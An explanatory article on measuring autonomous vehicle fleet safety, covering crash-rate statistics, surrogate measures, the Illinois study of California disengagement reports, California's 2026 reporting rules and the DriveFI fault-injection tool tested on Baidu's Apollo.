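# Measuring the safety of autonomous vehicle fleets as software, hardware and roads change

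## Driverless fleets, hazards and the arithmetic of rare crashes

An automated driving system (ADS) combines sensors, computers and software to do all of the driving within stated conditions. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, uses such systems to run a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. A fleet is all the vehicles that one operator runs with the same or closely related systems. Analysts measure a fleet's safety by dividing the number of harmful events by the amount of driving. But deaths and serious injuries are so rare that a fleet may drive tens of millions of miles between them, and the fleet changes over that distance. Engineers install new software, vehicles with different sensors arrive, and the service spreads to other streets and other weather, so last year's crash rate may not apply to the current fleet.

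### The driving system and its supervisors

A driving system repeats a loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) sense the surroundings. Perception software turns their signals into a list of objects, such as a cyclist, a parked van or a red light, with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Machine learning, meaning software that engineers fit to examples instead of writing rule by rule, does much of the perception and prediction and a growing share of the planning.

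Researchers often study Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, because its code is public and, as *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes, covers every stage from perception to control. Arp (2019) reports in *CSL researchers develop platform for scalable testing of autonomous vehicle safety* that a typical autonomous vehicle has more than 50 processors and accelerators running over 100 million lines of code.

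Because each part passes its output to the next, a fault in one can cause an error in a later one. If perception places a stopped lorry five metres too far away, the planner brakes too late even if it has no defect. Improvements also affect later parts. A retrained perception model gives the planner slightly different inputs, so engineers who changed only one part still have to test the whole system.

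Much of the early evidence comes from supervised driving, in which a trained operator sits at the wheel and can take over, an event engineers call a disengagement. By late 2020 Waymo's vehicles had covered more than 20 million miles on public roads, most of them with an operator in the seat, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Supervised miles are hard to interpret as safety evidence because the operator prevents some of the crashes that the system would have had. Engineers can only estimate, using a model, what would have happened without the takeover. On driverless miles nobody in the car can take over, so engineers can observe what follows from each mistake.

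Driverless vehicles log what their sensors detect and how their software responds, and operators search those logs for events ranging from collisions to needless slowing. In the United States, companies must also report crashes to the federal government under the Standing General Order, in force since 2021.

### Hazards, exposure and rates

A hazard is a situation or system behaviour that can lead to harm, whether or not a crash follows. An example is a car reacting late when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Most late reactions injure no one, but they are worth counting. Interpreting the count requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of driving or the number of encounters with the hazard during the period counted. Six late reactions in 3 million miles are a rate of 2 per million miles. If the cars met 1,200 such pedestrians in those miles, the rate is also 0.5% of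 encounters.

The rate per mile can change even when the rate per encounter does not. Suppose the operator moves the service into a denser district where pedestrians step out twice as often. With the same software, the rate per mile doubles while the rate per encounter stays at 0.5%. The cars are meeting different traffic within their operating conditions (the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic in which the system is approved to drive). In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) calculate risk by multiplying each scenario's exposure by the probability of a crash and the severity of the consequences, then adding up the products over all the operating conditions. New software mostly changes the probability of a crash, while roadworks, a new city or a wet winter change the exposure and often the probability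 as well.

### Early warnings and what they are worth

Since crashes are few, engineers look for commoner events that might stand in for them. The best-known measure is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For one car following another it is

time to collision = gap ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

A robotaxi travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a van travelling at 5 metres per second, is closing at 10 metres per second, so its time to collision is 2 seconds. The measure misses the danger when two cars travel five metres apart at the same motorway speed. Their closing speed is zero, so the formula predicts no collision, but if the first car braked sharply, the second would have almost no time to respond.

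Even where the formula works, it is unclear what value should cause alarm. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) calls the link between values of 1.0 to 2.5 seconds and real collision risk ambiguous, and the 2 seconds in the example falls within that range. Many encounters below 1.5 seconds end without contact. Statisticians can extrapolate from the most extreme near misses to crashes, but only by assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution, which is hard to check with so few crashes.

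Data on hard braking are easier to collect. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, tested whether hard braking tracks crashes, using braking data from cars connected to Google's Android Auto and police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Earlier work had required any substitute for crashes to have similar causes to crashes and to rise and fall in frequency with them. The paper's statistics address the second condition. In both states, segments with more hard braking per mile had higher crash rates, after accounting for road type, ramps and number of lanes. On one short freeway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had more than 80 crashes in ten years, drivers braked hard at over 70 times the average rate for California freeways. Hard braking also provides data on more roads, since 18 times as many segments had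 recorded hard braking as had recorded crashes.

The strength of the link differed between the states, with a regression coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, as such models usually do, doubling hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. The braking data came from September 2025 and the crashes from the preceding decade, so the comparison can only detect lasting features of a road. Season also matters, because harsh braking increases in late autumn, according to *Evaluating harsh braking events as a surrogate measure*, a separate study that linked each extra braking event on a segment to about 1% more expected crashes.

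These studies leave a larger gap for driverless fleets because they compare roads, not driving systems. A new release (a version of the driving software installed on the fleet) might brake more gently and still hit as many things. Another might brake hard for obstacles that are not there, which would raise the warning count and perhaps cause rear-end crashes, but the higher count would not indicate the risk to pedestrians. An operator that wants to measure safety by braking instead of crashes has to show that the two are related for its own vehicles, and has reason to check again when the software changes.

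### The rule of three

The standard model for counts of rare events is the Poisson distribution. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, then over m miles the expected number is rm, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = (rm)^k × e^(−rm) ÷ k!

For k = 0 this shrinks to e^(−rm), the chance that a fleet with crash rate r gets through m miles without one. To rule out the rate r with 95% confidence, the fleet must drive far enough that a clean record would be a 1-in-20 fluke if the rate really were that high. Setting e^(−rm) = 0.05 gives rm = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and so

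m ≈ 3 ÷ r

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Three divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million miles, all of them without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. (Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial, which gives the same answer at rates this low.)

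That figure is the cheapest result on offer. It shows only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is actually better takes far more driving, as the RAND figures make clear:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to rule out that rate | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
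|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if the fleet really is 20% better. A bigger advantage takes fewer miles to detect, which is why data from today's fleets can support some conclusions about injuries but few about deaths. Waymo states that its 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 are still too few for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

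The model assumes that crashes are independent and occur at a constant rate, and both assumptions are doubtful. Crashes are not quite independent if one foggy night or one software fault affects many cars at once, and the counts then vary more than the Poisson formula allows. Li and colleagues found such excess variation across road segments and switched to the negative binomial model, which allows for it. The constant rate is the weaker assumption for a fleet that keeps changing. The human benchmark changes too. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

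### Few miles on any one version

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) pointed out that Google and Tesla were updating their software as the miles accumulated, so the newest version had not driven the distances that the companies cited. *Certified Control* (2021) goes further, saying that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. That is too strong if taken literally, because most of a driving system usually survives an update and some updates fix known faults. Waymo (2023), for example, reported that very heavy fog in a San Francisco neighbourhood had caused trouble and that a release from shortly afterwards could handle fog that thick in tests. But nobody can tell from the size of an edit how much of the old evidence still applies.

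Waymo had reported 220.6 million driverless miles through March 2026, and its fleet drove another 50.7 million in the following quarter, or about 3.9 million a week. If a new release replaced the old one across the whole fleet every four weeks, each release would drive 15.6 million miles. With no deaths in those miles, the rule of three would exclude only death rates above 19 per 100 million miles, which is nearly 18 times the human rate in the RAND report. At that pace, the fleet would need 16 months to drive 275 million miles and would go through 17 or 18 releases.

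Injuries look more useful for judging a release. Human drivers at the RAND rate would have about 12 reported injuries over 15.6 million miles, so a release with only two or three would stand out. Comparing a release with its predecessor is much harder. Suppose a hazard has occurred once every 2 million miles, or about eight times per release. Even if the rate stays the same, the count will fall between 3 and 14 in 97% of releases. If an update makes the hazard 50% more frequent, the expected count rises to about 12, but the actual count has only a one in five chance of exceeding 14, so the worse release would usually look ordinary.

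Waymo deals with the shortage by combining all driverless miles, across software and hardware versions, in its public comparison with human drivers, because smaller portions would have less statistical power. This is a reasonable way to measure how the service as a whole has affected crash rates, but a poor way to detect a recent change. The last 15.6 million miles are about 6% of the total through June 2026, so if the newest release had doubled the crash rate over those miles, the pooled rate would have risen by only about 6%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) called for methods that account for updates during data collection. Bayesian statistics, which combines earlier evidence with data from new miles, is the main candidate.

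A release has a version number and a date, but changes in operating conditions are harder to identify, as *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) observes. The paper proposes judging any monitoring method by the changes it misses, its false alarms and its delay in detecting a change. At 3.9 million miles a week, the fleet drives another 15 million miles on public roads during a month spent waiting for more data.

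### Machine learning outside the car

Apart from driving the vehicle, machine learning does four separate jobs in measuring its safety, and each can go wrong in its own way.

Companies file written accounts of disengagements and crashes. Language software can group these accounts by cause, but it cannot recover a cause that the writer left out.

Another approach is to search for failures in simulation, where engineers can test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. There are far too many possible situations to try them all, so software looks for those most likely to end badly. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) used generated traffic scenarios at different levels of risk to score three versions of Apollo. Scores rose markedly from version 7.0 to 8.0, especially in turns, but barely changed from 8.0 to 9.0, for which Baidu had mostly reorganised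 the code. Such scores depend on which levels of risk are tested. In the same study, a rival system would have looked safer than Apollo on low-risk scenarios alone. A simulated failure proves that something can go wrong, but estimating how often it will requires data from real roads on how often vehicles meet that situation.

Finding events in driving logs supplies the counts for the arithmetic above. *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes Waymo's procedure. Algorithms flag candidate events, and Waymo tunes them to miss as few as possible, which produces many false alarms. Tiers of increasingly expert human reviewers then remove the false alarms. Reviewers can check a random sample instead of every candidate. If the algorithms flag 1,000 candidates in 10 million miles, and reviewers check a random 200 and confirm 6, the estimate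 is 30 real events, or 3 per million miles, with a wider margin of error than a full review would give. This calculation assumes that the algorithms miss nothing. If they catch only 80% of the events, the estimate rises to 3.75 per million miles. A new release could also make a kind of mistake that algorithms tuned on older driving do not flag, and its measured rate would then be too low.

Finally, a model can predict risk directly. In *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) train a model to estimate collision risk from everyday driving. They want to avoid labelling dangerous moments by hand and relying on measures that work only in the situations they were designed for. A learned score can account for more context than a measure based on one gap and two speeds. But, as with hard braking, its link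 to crashes must still be demonstrated, and the fleet may later meet traffic that differs from the training data.

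## Sorting disengagement reports by machine: the Illinois study

From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements, usually with a few words on what had gone wrong. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the reports once a year. In 2018 Banerjee, Jha and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign used software to sort them by cause. Their paper, *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, covers 26 months of reports, from September 2014 to November 2016. These came from 12 manufacturers and recorded 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 miles in autonomous mode, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents.

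Those totals combine very different test programmes. Waymo drove 95% of the miles but had 9% of the disengagements. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz together drove 0.4% of the miles and had nearly two-thirds of the disengagements. Bosch's cars averaged more than one disengagement per mile.

### From scanned pages to fault tags

Each company filed scanned documents in its own layout. The team ran them through Tesseract, Google's program for recognising printed characters, and typed out the pages where it failed. They then put the text into a common format, so that an entry from Nissan had the same fields as one from Waymo.

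To classify the entries, the researchers read the descriptions several times and built a dictionary of the phrases that companies used for failures. They linked these phrases to fault tags such as "recognition system", "planner", "sensor" and "software". For each disengagement, the program counted how many of each tag's phrases appeared in the description and assigned the tag with the most matches. If nothing matched, it marked the cause as unknown.

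In the last step, the team sorted the tags into two groups. The machine-learning group covered faults of perception, planning and control, in which the car misread a scene or made a poor decision. The computing group covered crashed programs, overloaded processors, failed sensors and similar faults. Companies had not disclosed their designs, so the team worked from its own diagram of a typical driving system, pieced together from technical documents.

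On 25 May 2016, a Nissan test driver took over a Leaf, and Nissan logged the reason as "The AV didn't see the lead vehicle". Suppose the dictionary lists both "didn't see" and "lead vehicle" under the recognition tag, but only "lead vehicle" under the planner tag. The recognition tag then wins by two votes to one. The study gave this entry the recognition tag and so counted it as a machine-learning fault. It put another Nissan entry, "Software module froze", in the computing group.

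Some entries required more judgement. Waymo logged one disengagement as being "for a recklessly behaving road user". The study tagged it "environment" and classed it as a machine-learning problem, reasoning that undetected cyclists, roadworks and bad weather are all problems of interpreting sensor data. But a test driver might also take over because someone nearby was driving dangerously, even when the system was working properly, so this rule probably inflates the share of disengagements attributed to machine learning.

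Keyword voting is also less reliable when a company describes a familiar fault in new words. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, criticised it for leaving many causes unknown and used a trained language model instead. The model had learned general English from Wikipedia and a large collection of books. They trained it further on sentences about causes and effects, then on disengagement reports in which three student workers had marked the words describing each cause and effect. Given "disengagement due to planning discrepancy", the model should pick out "planning discrepancy" as the cause. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used no fixed categories. Ward's program grouped the 2023 reports by similarity of wording, and Ward then labelled each group by hand. Researchers have since applied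 language models to crash narratives too.

Before training their model, Zhang and colleagues dropped every report that gave the cause in fewer than five words, along with all entries from Apple and Uber, which repeated the same text. One of Uber's entries reads "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion".

### What went wrong, and whether it went wrong less often

Banerjee and colleagues attributed 64% of disengagements to machine learning. Perception faults, such as missed traffic lights or lane markings, made up about 44% of all disengagements, and planning and control faults made up about 20%. Computing faults made up another 33.6%.

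The paper's abstract applies the 64% to all disengagements, but the published breakdown by cause covers only five companies. The team set aside Tesla because the program could not classify 98% of Tesla's entries. The other four (Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo) had 1,431 disengagements, or 27% of the total. Weighting their percentages by their disengagement counts gives 64%, so the figure appears to rest on those four companies. The breakdown omits Bosch, Mercedes-Benz and Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, which together had 3,711 disengagements.

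Among the four companies, the machine-learning share ranges from 3% at Volkswagen to 88% at Delphi. Some of that gap may come from how people wrote the logs. A typical Volkswagen entry reads "watchdog error", meaning a timer tripped because a program had stopped responding. A company can seem to have computing faults because it files error codes, or perception faults because its drivers describe the traffic.

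The study also examined whether the cars improved with practice, and found a correlation of −0.87 between the logarithm of the miles driven so far and the logarithm of disengagements per mile, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line fall. This is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, for two reasons. The calculation pools all the companies, so part of the correlation reflects that Waymo had both the most miles and the lowest rate. Miles also enter both quantities, once as distance and once as the divisor of the rate. If a test plan fixes the number of disengagements in advance, the rate falls whenever the cars drive further, even if the software has not improved.

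Comparing each company with itself avoids the first problem. Six companies reported both miles and disengagements in both annual reports, and four of them had fewer disengagements per mile in the second. Waymo's rate fell by three-quarters, from 0.80 to 0.19 per 1,000 miles. Nissan's fell by 90%, Cruise's by 97% and Mercedes-Benz's by 15%, while the rates at Bosch and Delphi more than doubled. The figures don't show whether the falls came from better software, easier roads or a change in what the company reported.

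### The accident estimate

The paper's best-known result is that self-driving cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers in accidents per mile. DMV had blacked out vehicle identifiers in some of the accident reports, so the team could not work out a rate for each car. It used an indirect estimate instead:

accidents per mile = disengagements per mile ÷ disengagements per accident

Waymo's median car had 0.000745 disengagements per mile, and the company had about 18 disengagements for every accident. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.0000414 accidents per mile, or one every 24,000 miles. The study's rate for human drivers was one accident per 500,000 miles, so Waymo's rate was 20.7 times as high.

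Dividing accidents by miles driven gives a lower number. Waymo had 25 accidents in 1,060,200 miles, or one every 42,000 miles, which is about 12 times the human rate. The two estimates differ because the median car had more disengagements per mile than the fleet as a whole. The gap is larger for Cruise. Its indirect estimate, 4,421 times the human rate, is the top of the published range, but 14 accidents in 10,015 miles come to about 700 times. The bottom of the range seems to come from a misplaced decimal point. The paper lists Nissan at 15.285 times the human rate, but its own figures for Nissan give 153, which would make Waymo's 20.7 the lowest. Nissan and Delphi had one accident each, too few for a reliable estimate of either company's rate.

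The difference in what the two sides counted matters more than any of these corrections. California required companies to report every collision involving a test vehicle, however slight and on any kind of road. In more than 80% of the accidents, the vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 miles per hour. Most were rear-end bumps or sideswipes, and none caused serious injury. The human figure of one per 500,000 miles is close to the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles. That rate leaves out a 5 mph bump at a traffic light after which the driver drives on, though a company would have to report the same bump to a test car. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem in a footnote saying that their human data cover only highways and freeways.

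The size of the resulting error is unknown because nobody had counted human drivers' minor bumps in the same way. Test drivers prevent some crashes, which biases the comparison in the opposite direction. The absence of serious injuries is also weak evidence of safety, since human drivers at the RAND rate would have had fewer than one reported injury in 1.1 million miles.

In the university's announcement of October 2019, Arp reported that human-driven cars were "up to 4000 times less likely" to have an accident, without the caveat about reporting thresholds. The article then explained the figure as a measure of how often the technology disengaged, which is different from how often it had accidents. Its main purpose was to present a platform for injecting errors into the hardware and software of simulated cars, part of the same line of work as DriveFI. The group was working with companies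 including Samsung and NVIDIA, and had found more than 500 cases in which Apollo failed to handle a problem and an accident followed. The argument for the platform is that dangerous errors are too rare on the road to wait for, and it does not depend on the 4,000 figure.

### Disengagements as a measure of safety

Disengagement counts are hard to compare because each company judged for itself which takeovers met California's reporting criteria. The state asked for a report when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Bosch and Cruise classed all their disengagements as planned tests. The car initiated every reported disengagement at Volkswagen and half of those at Waymo. In the later, larger collection of reports that Zhang and colleagues studied, test drivers initiated more than 80% of disengagements.

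A company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the software is identical. Publishing a ranking of companies by disengagement count rewards the second company, though the first may well be running the safer test. It also rewards companies for testing on empty roads in good weather, and Banerjee and colleagues note that not every company reported its test conditions.

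California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026), the press release for the latest annual reports, warns that they are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people still use them that way. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a campaign group's statement on the 2025 data, gives less than 700 miles between interventions for Nuro, nearly 20,000 for Waymo and 60,000 for Zoox. Zoox's figure could mean that its system was three times as reliable as Waymo's, but it is just as possible that the companies drove on different streets or gave their drivers different instructions.

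The count is more useful for comparing releases within one company, provided that the routes and the rules for drivers stay the same. Even then the drivers themselves may change. Banerjee and colleagues found that Waymo's test drivers took slightly longer to respond as the miles accumulated, with a weak correlation of 0.19, and they interpreted this as declining alertness. If people watch a better system less closely, they will catch fewer of its mistakes, and the count will fall partly for the wrong reason. (The response times need some caution, since Volkswagen reported one of nearly four hours.)

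Disengagements mostly lose their meaning as a measure when nobody is at the wheel. California's definition did cover driverless test cars, counting cases where safety required someone to deactivate the system. But companies did not have to report disengagements once they held a deployment permit, the licence for regular service. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's driving under its deployment permit at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. By comparison, all companies together drove about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless.

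### California's rules since April 2026

California ended disengagement reporting with new regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters had argued that the old rule could flood the department with reports of routine handovers unrelated to safety. The DMV describes that rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the written definition covered only failures and takeovers required for safety. Given this discrepancy, companies probably interpreted the rule in different ways too.

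Several narrower reports have taken the place of the old one. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists them by type of permit:

| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | Within days, then monthly | Within days, then monthly | Within days, then monthly |
| System failures in which a human took over | Monthly | None | Quarterly, mainly for cars that need a driver ready to take over |
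| Immobilised vehicles | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

The collision rules applied immediately. Monthly reporting of the other items began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September, so by December 2026 the new series covered only a few months. Since 1 July, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The new regulations do not change the state utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech notes.

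The system-failure report is the closest successor to the disengagement report. It covers a malfunction that keeps the driving system from doing its job reliably, and only when a human takes over in response. It is debatable whether Nissan's undetected vehicle would qualify, because a perception model can miss a car while every component is working as built. If companies read "malfunction" strictly, many of the faults that the Illinois study counted as machine learning could disappear from the public record. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) offers nine cause codes, including software, hardware, weather and construction. A company can enter several codes for one event, whereas the Illinois program assigned only one tag. But "software issue" is a single code, so anyone separating perception faults from planning faults must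 still work from the written description.

The braking reports are more precise. The California DMV's regulation covers any braking by the driving system that exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts speed by 3 metres per second or more, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. The company must state what kind of object triggered the braking, how far away it was and how fast the car was closing on it. The time to collision can be calculated from the distance and closing speed. Companies may report "no recognized object", so the data could help identify cars that brake for things that are not there. However, the requirement applies only to test permits, so it does not cover Waymo's commercial service.

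Companies do have to report immobilisations of their deployed cars, which the state previously learned about from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly paper. A stop counts under the new rule only if the car blocks a traffic lane, cannot continue and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips that night, so many of those stops might not have counted.

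The change closes a gap in collision reporting. The old rules did not require companies to report crashes of deployed cars to the DMV, although federal rules required them to report to the federal government. The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found that Waymo's DMV reports omitted a six-car crash in January 2025 that involved one of its vehicles and killed a man. California now requires collision reports in the federal format under every type of permit, and will continue to do so even if the federal requirement ends.

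The new data will still be awkward to use for judging a software update. Companies must identify the vehicle in each immobilisation and braking report and report the miles each test vehicle drove, so analysts should be able to calculate rates for individual test cars. But neither form has a field for the software version, so an analyst who sees hard braking double between September and October cannot tell whether a new release arrived in between. DMV can ask for the version when it looks into a particular incident.

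## Finding dangerous faults in simulation: DriveFI

Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a value in a car's hardware or software to see how the car responds. Choosing which value to corrupt and when is hard, because most corrupted values have no effect on the driving. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, a tool that makes this choice with a statistical model of the driving system. The Illinois group behind the 2018 disengagement study built it with the chipmaker NVIDIA. In the paper, DriveFI selected 561 faults, and simulation confirmed 460 of them as hazards. The paper is probably the source of the university's figure of more than 500 accidents in Apollo.

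DriveFI can inject faults into both hardware and software. In hardware, it flips one or two bits in the result of an instruction on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the neural networks. This imitates the effect of radiation or a voltage spike. In software, it overwrites a value that one module passes to the next, such as the distance to an obstacle or the throttle command. It sets a bounded value to its minimum or maximum, and doubles or halves an unbounded one, such as speed. It replaces a category with another, so the software may register a pedestrian as a vehicle or not at all. The researchers chose the values by hand and defined 41 software fault types. Each fault lasts one camera frame by default.

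### Safety potential

DriveFI judges danger by comparing two distances. The stopping distance is how far the car travels before it comes to rest under its maximum comfortable braking. The safety envelope is how far it can travel without hitting anything. The difference is the safety potential:

safety potential = safety envelope − stopping distance

The car is safe while the potential is above zero both ahead and to the side. Lane edges count as objects, so drifting out of the lane is unsafe too. A fault is critical if the potential is positive without the fault and zero or negative with it.

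In the paper's motorway example, a car is accelerating at 33.5 metres per second (75 mph) when another driver cuts in ahead, reducing the potential from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car speeds up, the potential falls below zero, and braking can no longer prevent a crash.

The paper gives no braking rate. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a straight road, its stopping distance at this speed is speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate), or about 112 metres.

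| Moment | Speed | Envelope | Stopping distance | Safety potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut-in | 33.5 m/s | 132 m | 112 m | 20 m |
| After the cut-in | 33.5 m/s | 114 m | 112 m | 2 m |
| After the throttle fault | 33.8 m/s | 114 m | 114 m | 0 m |

The throttle fault is dangerous only if it occurs at the right moment. After the cut-in, an extra 0.3 metres per second is enough to use up the margin. DriveFI's model works in steps of about 0.13 seconds, so a fault lasting one step would have to add about 2.2 metres per second squared of acceleration, which many cars can manage. Before the cut-in, the same fault would have to add about 21 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration due to gravity.

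This measure is strict in moving traffic because the paper takes the envelope as the distance to the nearest object, even though a car ahead on a motorway keeps moving. A driver following two seconds behind at 33.5 metres per second has a gap of 67 metres and, at the same braking rate, a potential of −45 metres. Drivers follow at that distance every day without crashing. A negative potential is therefore a reason to run a full simulation, which DriveFI does for every fault it selects.

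### Predicting the effect of a fault

Simulating one fault took about nine minutes, so the researchers used a Bayesian network to predict quickly which faults were worth simulating. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable's probabilities depend on its causes.

DriveFI's network has variables for the tracked objects and lanes, the car's motion, the planner's raw commands, and the final throttle, brake and steering commands. Within one time step, the arrows follow the flow of data through the software, for example from the objects and the car's motion to the raw commands, and from the raw commands to the final ones. Arrows between steps show how the current state and commands affect the next state. The network spans three consecutive steps and uses the same rules throughout the drive.

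Each rule is a normal distribution whose mean is a weighted sum of the causes. For example, the final throttle is roughly a weight times the raw throttle command, plus random scatter. The researchers estimated the weights and scatter from simulated drives using expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that looks for the values that make the recorded data most probable. They included random faults in some drives because certain variables hardly change in normal driving, and the data would not otherwise show their effects.

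To predict the effect of a fault, DriveFI uses the "do" operation from causal inference. For example, do(throttle = 0.6) fixes the throttle at 0.6 and removes the network's arrows leading into it. The throttle value then affects the car's next speed but not the network's inferences about the planner or the road. If 0.6 were entered as an ordinary observation instead, the network would infer that the planner had probably commanded more speed, perhaps because the road was clear. Variables that the fault cannot influence keep the values recorded in a fault-free drive.

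The whole search runs as follows:

1. Drive the scenario in the simulator without faults and record every variable.
2. For each frame and each fault type, apply the "do" operation and find the most probable speed, heading and steering angle at the next step.
3. Calculate the car's next position, then its stopping distance if it brakes hard with the steering held still.
4. Subtract that distance from the envelope, and select the fault if the potential has gone from positive to zero or below.
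5. Run each selected fault in the full simulator.

In the motorway example, step 2 would predict a speed of 33.8 metres per second and step 4 would select the fault. Only steps 1 and 5 need the simulator.

### Random faults and selected faults

The team tested NVIDIA's DriveAV on three simulated motorways and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 on three simulated city routes. It counted a hazard whenever the car came within 1 metre of an object in its path or left its lane. It ran each scenario 50 times without faults and recorded no hazards.

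About 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced none either. They included 2,400 GPU faults in DriveAV, of which 1.9% silently altered a driving command and 7.35% crashed or froze the software. The researchers expected a backup system to handle crashes and freezes but did not test one.

A driving system absorbs most brief faults because it recalculates its commands many times a second from new sensor readings. Combining several sensors and tracking objects over time limits the effect of one bad reading, and the controller smooths sudden jumps in the commands. If the car still speeds up, the planner can brake to compensate. In one run, DriveAV recovered from 30 consecutive frames of corrupted throttle. Its separate neural network for finding drivable space helped when a fault deleted an obstacle or a lane. Brief faults are also often harmless because, for most of a drive, nothing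 is close enough to hit.

Longer faults were more dangerous. In Apollo, as few as 20 throttle faults led to an unsafe state, because the car had no time left to slow down.

The Bayesian search ran only on Apollo. With 41 fault types and 2,400 frames, each scenario had 98,400 candidate faults, and simulating them all would have taken 615 days. The search took under 4 hours to select 561 faults across the three scenarios. In simulation, 460 of these (82%) caused hazards, nearly all of them collisions with a pedestrian. The critical faults occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames.

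One scenario had no critical frames because all the other vehicles were in a different lane. In the other two, deleting a pedestrian was critical when Apollo first registered them, and commanding acceleration was critical when Apollo began to brake. Bends were also dangerous in one scenario, because Apollo tends to follow the car ahead when lane markings disappear, and on some bends there was no car to follow. The throttle command accounted for 24% of the selected faults and the input to the controller for another 18%. More than half of the fault types were never selected.

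The paper overstates the speed-up at 3,690 times. That figure is the 615 days needed to test one scenario exhaustively divided by the 4 hours spent searching three, and it omits the 54 hours spent simulating the selected faults. Testing all three scenarios exhaustively would take 1,845 days, so the speed-up is closer to 760 times. Counting the drives used to fit the network would lower it further.

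The comparison with random injection is also uneven. At least 460 of the 295,200 Apollo candidates were dangerous, so a uniform random sample of 5,000 should have contained about eight, and the chance of it containing none is less than 1 in 2,000. The random injections must therefore have been milder on average, and nearly half of them were GPU faults in DriveAV, which the Bayesian search never examined. The search still saves a lot of time. About one candidate in 640 is known to be dangerous, so random testing of the same pool would need around four days of simulation per hazard, whereas DriveFI found one for every eight minutes of searching and simulation. The paper reports no systematic check of the candidates the network rejected, so it is unclear how many dangerous faults the network missed.

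### Wet roads, following traffic and new releases

DriveFI's vehicle model leaves out skidding, weather and slopes. If a wet road halved the braking rate in the motorway example, the stopping distance would double to 224 metres and the safety potential would be negative even before the cut-in. The list of critical frames found for a dry road therefore can't be assumed to apply to a wet one.

The scenarios also leave out some dangers. The car never changes lanes and nothing drives behind it, so a fault that makes it brake hard cannot cause a rear-end crash. This is a serious omission, because rear-end crashes were among the most common in the California accident reports.

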